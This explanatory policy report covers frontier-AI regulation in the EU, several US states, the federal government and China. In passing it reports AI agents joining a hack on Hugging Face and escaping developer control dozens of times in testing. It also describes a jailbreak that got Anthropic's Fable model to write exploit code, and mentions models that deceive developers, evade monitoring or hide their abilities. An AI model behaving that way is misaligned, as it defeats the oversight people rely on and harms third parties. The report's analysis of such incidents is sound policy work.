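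An evaluation could give the AI Office its own evidence of whether a model can break out of a closed environment. Investigators would also need internal records and interviews with employees to find out how well OpenAI or Anthropic built the environment, how quickly staff noticed the escape, or whether managers ignored a warning. The rules on models let investigators demand records but not inspect premises. In cases about systems, they can inspect premises, but only within the EU. Much of the evidence about an American laboratory's tests is likely to be in the United States, so the AI Office will depend heavily on what the company hands over and what whistleblowers report.

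## What do California, New York and other American states require?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California is better placed than the EU to investigate them. Its main law on powerful models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about the most serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. States also regulate particular uses of AI, but in May 2026 Colorado repealed the most ambitious of those laws before it took effect.

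### What SB 53 demands

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since the start of 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

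A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

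The company must review its framework every year. It can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Any frontier developer that releases a new frontier model, or substantially modifies one, must publish a *transparency report* by the release date. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 does not require a company to send a regulator the detailed evidence behind those summaries.

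SB 53 is clearer than EU law about models that have not yet been released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

Developers must also report *critical safety incidents* to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

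- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

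The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing *covered employees* who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have no protection under this law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

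California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for large frontier developers only. Only the attorney general can seek it. The maximum is small for these companies. One with $10 billion in revenue would risk 0.01% of that revenue per violation, while the EU can fine a model provider of that size up to 3%.

### What SB 1047 would have added

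Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version with amendments proposed by a California State Assembly committee also included a state Board of Frontier Models and mandatory outside audits. SB 53 contains none of these provisions.

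Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing SB 1047, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53. Industry lobbying weakened that bill too, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

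The milder approach has serious arguments in its favor. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong practices, but waiting leaves the public unprotected. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because companies design their own safeguards and the evidence they disclose helps the state write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

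So far, though, California has relied on companies' claims much more than it has verified them. SB 53 gives the state no power to test models, and most of what the state receives is companies' summaries of their own work. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

### Has OpenAI broken the law?

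The first public accusation came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had complained that OpenAI appeared to have released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards required by OpenAI's own safety framework. The framework required them because the model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. They were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

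OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Whichever side is right, the dispute shows a weakness in SB 53, because a company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely, and the attorney general would then have to prove what they mean.

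The watchdog's second complaint looks stronger. It alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, sorts models into risk tiers. The company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but its reports on them did not mention the tiers.

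OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It did assess the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It says the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet particular regulations. That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, which both documents cover, but much less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

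By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. If a court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

SB 53's reporting duty failed its first major test. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Mission Local. Yet Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

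This is because three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that none of those applied. The fourth requires deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the institute thinks it is far from clear that the breach qualified. OpenAI reported the same breach to the EU's AI Office.

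This is a bad threshold for reporting, because filing a report takes a company very little effort and California needs the warning as much as the AI Office does. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The state had to investigate by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than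 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so being close to a laboratory does not guarantee access to its records. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

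Newsom has moved much closer to the bill he vetoed. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, are not yet law. They include safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

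### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise, which adopted much of the California text but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

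The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) differ from California's in a few important ways.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
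| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |

If a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027 that a critical safety incident has probably occurred, it must tell New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday but has until March 16 to tell California. In practice, the shorter deadline will probably become the national one, since companies won't want to explain why they reported to California later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version of the act also aligned some key definitions with California's. These definitions matter because a reporting deadline applies only to incidents that they cover.

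The new office may matter more than the deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make and enforce rules, so New York could fill in details without waiting for the legislature. Before it was rewritten, the bill would have let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP. Those amounts are not a guide to the penalties in the final act.

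On July 6, 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't need to have a framework or an audit until a year later.

### Colorado gives up its high-risk law

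Colorado took the EU's other approach and regulated how AI is used. Its 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems and imposed a duty to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful discrimination by an AI system. Companies would have had to carry out impact assessments and run risk-management programs. A Denver supermarket that used a tool to rank job applicants would have had to check it for bias without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain.

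The law never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court. Attorney General Phil Weiser then said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB26-189, on May 14. It will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

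Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, and the impact assessments.

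Notice and human review are useful, and they cost a small employer much less than an impact assessment. But they leave most of the work to the applicant. A woman whom the tool marks down can ask for a person to review the decision, but she can't see how the tool treated the other 4,999 applicants. Only the employer or the software firm can make that comparison, and the new law no longer requires them to. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, though people usually invoke it after the harm has occurred.

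### Companion chatbots and AI-generated content

California has been more willing to regulate uses that affect children. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that only handle customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must direct users at risk to crisis services.

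When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. The obvious weakness is that operators who never check ages have fewer duties. Unlike SB 53, the law lets someone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without waiting for the attorney general. New York's own companion law, in effect since November 2025, requires the three-hour reminders for adults as well.

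Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, covers images, video and audio made by generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden mark in the content, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool that lets anyone check whether the provider's system made or altered a file. The legislature postponed the law's start to August 2, 2026, the day the EU's transparency rules began. Unlike the EU's rules, the law does not cover text. Separate duties begin for large online platforms in 2027 and for camera makers in 2028.

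California also requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Every disclosure law raises the question of how much a state can make a company reveal before the information loses its value.

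Texas has a narrower AI law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits building or deploying systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. Such intent is hard to prove against the maker of a general chatbot. The EU's new ban on undressing apps avoids this problem by also covering output that is foreseeable but unintended.

### Can Washington displace the state laws?

President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI with an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. It singled out Colorado's rule on algorithmic discrimination, but its plan for a national law would have left state child safety rules in place.

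An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. Only Colorado clearly retreated. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's campaign and the EU's decision to delay its own high-risk rules among the reasons. The threat seems to have worked best against a law that was already in trouble within its own state.

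Congress has not managed to block state AI rules either. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill also failed. Barmann reported that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

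The argument against fifty sets of rules is mainly about cost. A large company can hire lawyers in every state, but a firm with twelve employees cannot, so it may sell its product in only a few states or not at all. Opponents also object that, because no developer will train a separate model for California, a legislature most Americans cannot vote for ends up setting rules for the whole country.

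The states reply that without their laws there would currently be no binding rules. Newsom accuses the federal government of a "reckless failure" to create meaningful oversight. The three frontier laws are also much more alike than their critics suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. New York has also prepared for federal regulation. Its office can let companies meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

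The states have the better case on frontier models, because the heaviest duties apply to a handful of very rich companies, which can satisfy all three laws with one framework, one audit and one 72-hour reporting procedure. The objection is stronger against laws that regulate how AI is used. The software firm with the recruitment tool might need different notices, records and review procedures in each state, and it has far less money to pay for them.

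California's legislature accepted that uniform rules have value when it passed SB 53, which bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. But SB 53 also set statewide requirements in place of local ones. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, developers could again decide for themselves whether to tell any American authority that they had lost control of a model.

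## How does the US federal government control the release of powerful models?

No federal statute requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI agreed to a White House request to offer its next model to a few selected customers first. Critics say these actions amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved.

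### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining *covered frontier models* before release. The order does not define that term, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking skills would therefore seem to fall outside the framework.

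A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run until the release to trusted partners. If the developer wanted power companies to have the model as trusted partners on March 31, it could give the government access on March 1. The article adds that the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have the model before everyone else does.

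The administration had considered going further. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had called for FDA-style approval before release, according to Lawfare. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a May draft proposed a voluntary review of up to 90 days. Trump declined to sign an earlier version on May 21 because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS.

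The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This statement covers only that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work on the framework. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, did most of the testing that has become public. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

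It also lists several ways the new framework could fail. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. Federal systems holding sensitive information about leading models would also be an attractive target for spies.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

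The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

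Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers.

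On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who would decide when the models could return.

Lutnick began easing the controls on June 26, when he allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable became available to the public again the next day.

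By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during routine coding. It had also promised to give the government early access to any future model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around it. Anthropic will supply staff and computing power for the tests. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Lutnick as saying the company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. The dispute over one bypass thus gave the government a standing role in testing, which no AI statute entitles it to demand.

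### Can a chatbot's answer be an export?

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. This is called a *deemed export*. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

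Commerce imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

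The letter cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Lawyers mainly doubt whether a customer who uses a model receives any controlled technology, because the customer sees the model's answers but never its parameters or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. It adds that Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

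The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use the answers for distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the answers to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover *object code*, the version of a program that computers run, even though an expert can work backward from it to the source code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make object code a controlled release, distillation should not make a chatbot's answers one. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a leading product than reverse-engineering object code.

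The letter was also far broader than the danger it cited. A power aimed at Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off civilians in countries such as Norway. The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

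The government has a stronger case for restricting access by foreign employees who work directly with a model's parameters, because giving someone the parameters probably is a release, as the Harvard essay accepts. Mayer Brown also accepts that fears of misuse by foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but neither point supports a worldwide ban on customers.

A court may never rule on the Commerce Department's legal theory. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot. If so, the department could use the same theory against another developer.

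### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

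OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. It said it limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," The Information reported. After CAISI tested the model and company officials met with government officials, the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

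The White House has denied that it conducts oversight of AI models. It said such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation," in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. But if Altman described the arrangement correctly, officials decided which businesses could use a commercial product, which is oversight in the ordinary sense.

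The framework was supposed to make this process more regular. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) could still not establish which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

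### Does this amount to licensing?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later made the same argument at length. The two think tanks are from different political camps, so the criticism is not purely partisan.

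A license is permission that a company must have before it acts, with a penalty for acting without it. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic needed a license to give foreign users access to Fable, and it faced prosecution if it gave them access without one.

OpenAI was under no such legal duty, but it had just seen the government shut down the products of a competitor, Anthropic. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Anthropic had resisted requests to pull Fable off the market voluntarily. The shutdown made the government's next request hard to refuse, even though it was technically voluntary.

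"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated Fable and GPT-5.6, but those cases involved only two companies in one month and do not establish a general system. No public evidence shows that every developer needs approval, or that officials have held back a model since July. Whether the term has applied since then depends largely on a document that the administration will not release.

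In June, the government also acted without most of the protections that normally come with a license. Under a licensing statute, a developer could usually read the criteria before training a model. The NSA's tests are classified, so a developer may not know which results would count against its model. A licensing authority would normally have to explain a refusal, whereas Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specific reason.

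Neither company had a deadline to rely on, either. GPT-5.6 launched publicly only 13 days after its preview, but the order would not have prevented a six-month delay. Lutnick's restrictions applied "until further notice."

Appeals and court review are the hardest protections to replace informally. The order names nobody to hear appeals and says it creates no rights enforceable in court. Legion LegalTech could challenge a formal directive, but a company that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge in court, and a customer that officials leave off the list may not know it was considered.

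Without published reasons, it is also impossible to rule out favoritism. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some observers therefore suspected the June directive was a punishment. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the current system has no obvious way to detect it.

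### The case for speed and discretion

The administration has a reasonable case for acting quickly. If someone finds a way to make a public model attack hospitals, officials cannot spend a year writing a regulation before they act. Some of their evidence may be classified, and publishing the exact tests would help developers train models to pass them. The delays were also short, and Fable returned with a better filter. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

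Informal control also suits a president who worries about China, because officials can drop a request as soon as it stops being useful, while a statute based on a misjudgment of the technology can burden companies for years. David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar," opposed even the informal restrictions. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warns that the country departs from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril."

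These arguments justify a fast decision much better than they justify months of silence afterward. A law could let Commerce suspend a model immediately but require written reasons within ten days and a court hearing within thirty. Judges already handle classified evidence in other cases. The government could also publish the kinds of abilities it tests for while keeping the individual tests secret.

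Speed also depends on preparation. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that the administration had not hired the experts it needed and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system." If Anthropic's later tests were right, a well-staffed agency could have run the same comparison with weaker models before switching off a product with a huge number of users.

### Three bills in Congress

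Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. None of the three is law.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
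|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Testing | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations, with approval required before release | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies |
| Blocking power | Can block a dangerous model | Can refuse to approve an advanced model | Can block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |
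| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

Only the MONITOR Act is plainly a licensing law, a difference that would matter most when the regulator is slow. If a company finished a model before the regulator had made up its mind, it would have to wait under the MONITOR Act but could apparently release the model under the FRONTIER Act unless the regulator stepped in. Requiring approval is safer if the regulator is competent and well staffed, but an understaffed one could hold up harmless models for months.

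Without binding standards, a developer under the FRONTIER Act could spend a year on a model and still not know what would make the regulator block it. That would put part of the June problem into law, although a statute could at least require the regulator to explain its decisions.

The draft SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious proposal, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could seek compensation from a developer whose agents broke into its systems. But most of the act's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, and the government would probably have to rely on requests and export controls until then.

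Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. He seems least likely to sign the MONITOR Act, because his order rejects mandatory licensing.

### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's proposals

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill for such a process that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

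Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This standard would have protected Anthropic in June, because officials would have struggled to describe a narrow bypass as an imminent catastrophe. It would also protect the developer of a dangerous model, because before release a regulator may have strong evidence that the model could help attackers but no evidence that anyone is about to use it that way. Court review is valuable, but this standard of proof would make the blocking power very hard to use.

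The critics were also concerned because evaluators would not need a license, which could let a developer choose a lenient one. They also worried because the bill would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went considerably further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

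Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that leading companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor cannot. But the plan covers only frontier laboratories, and the waiting period would slow Anthropic's own research. The charge fits the leaked bill better, because a high standard of proof and weaker state laws would both have helped Anthropic.

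It also fits the administration's own framework. The June order told agencies to design the rules "with AI developers" and, as Just Security observes, mentioned no one else. The three bills at least let smaller companies, customers and the public read and object to the proposed rules before they take effect.

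## How does China approve and police generative AI services?

Before a company can offer a general chatbot to the Chinese public, it normally has to test the product, send the results to the internet regulator and wait for the product to be listed on a public register. China has openly checked more than a thousand services before release, while the White House denies that it oversees AI models. But the Chinese checks mostly cover what a chatbot writes, and barely cover what a very capable model could do.

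### What the 2023 measures require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, including those provided through an API.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They must also take effective steps against discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and make their output more accurate. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and report the violation.

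During an inspection, the provider has to explain where its training data came from, how workers labeled it and how the algorithms work. Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it.

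### How a filing works

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people. The measures do not define this test further. Because users can ask a general chatbot about politics, its provider would be unwise to assume the service is exempt.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a chatbot on its own model and wants to launch it.

1. The company tests its training data, model and safeguards, and writes an assessment report. The 2024 version of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* told providers to submit this report when they file.
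2. It applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.
3. The CAC completes the filing at national level and adds the chatbot to its public list.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

A filing works much like a license, because a company that launches without one breaks Article 17 and risks suspension. The measures nonetheless distinguish filings from permits. They set no deadline for the CAC and list no grounds for refusing a filing. The public list includes only services whose filings were accepted, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies failed or gave up.

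An application that calls a filed model directly takes a shorter route. If a travel agency adds a trip planner that runs on the Hangzhou company's model, it registers the planner with the local CAC office instead of making a national filing. An agency that retrained the model would probably have to file for itself, because it would no longer be calling the filed model directly.

| Running total | End of 2025 | August 31, 2026 | October 31, 2026 |
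|---|---|---|---|
| Services filed nationally | 748 | 1,112 | 1,245 |
| Applications registered locally | 435 | 731 | 955 |

The totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October 2026 the CAC added 133 services, more than two a day. Officials probably could not repeat many of each company's tests at that rate, so they likely rely heavily on the reports.

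Foreign brands can also complete filings. Apple's AI features did so for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline alongside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### The test the Hangzhou company has to pass

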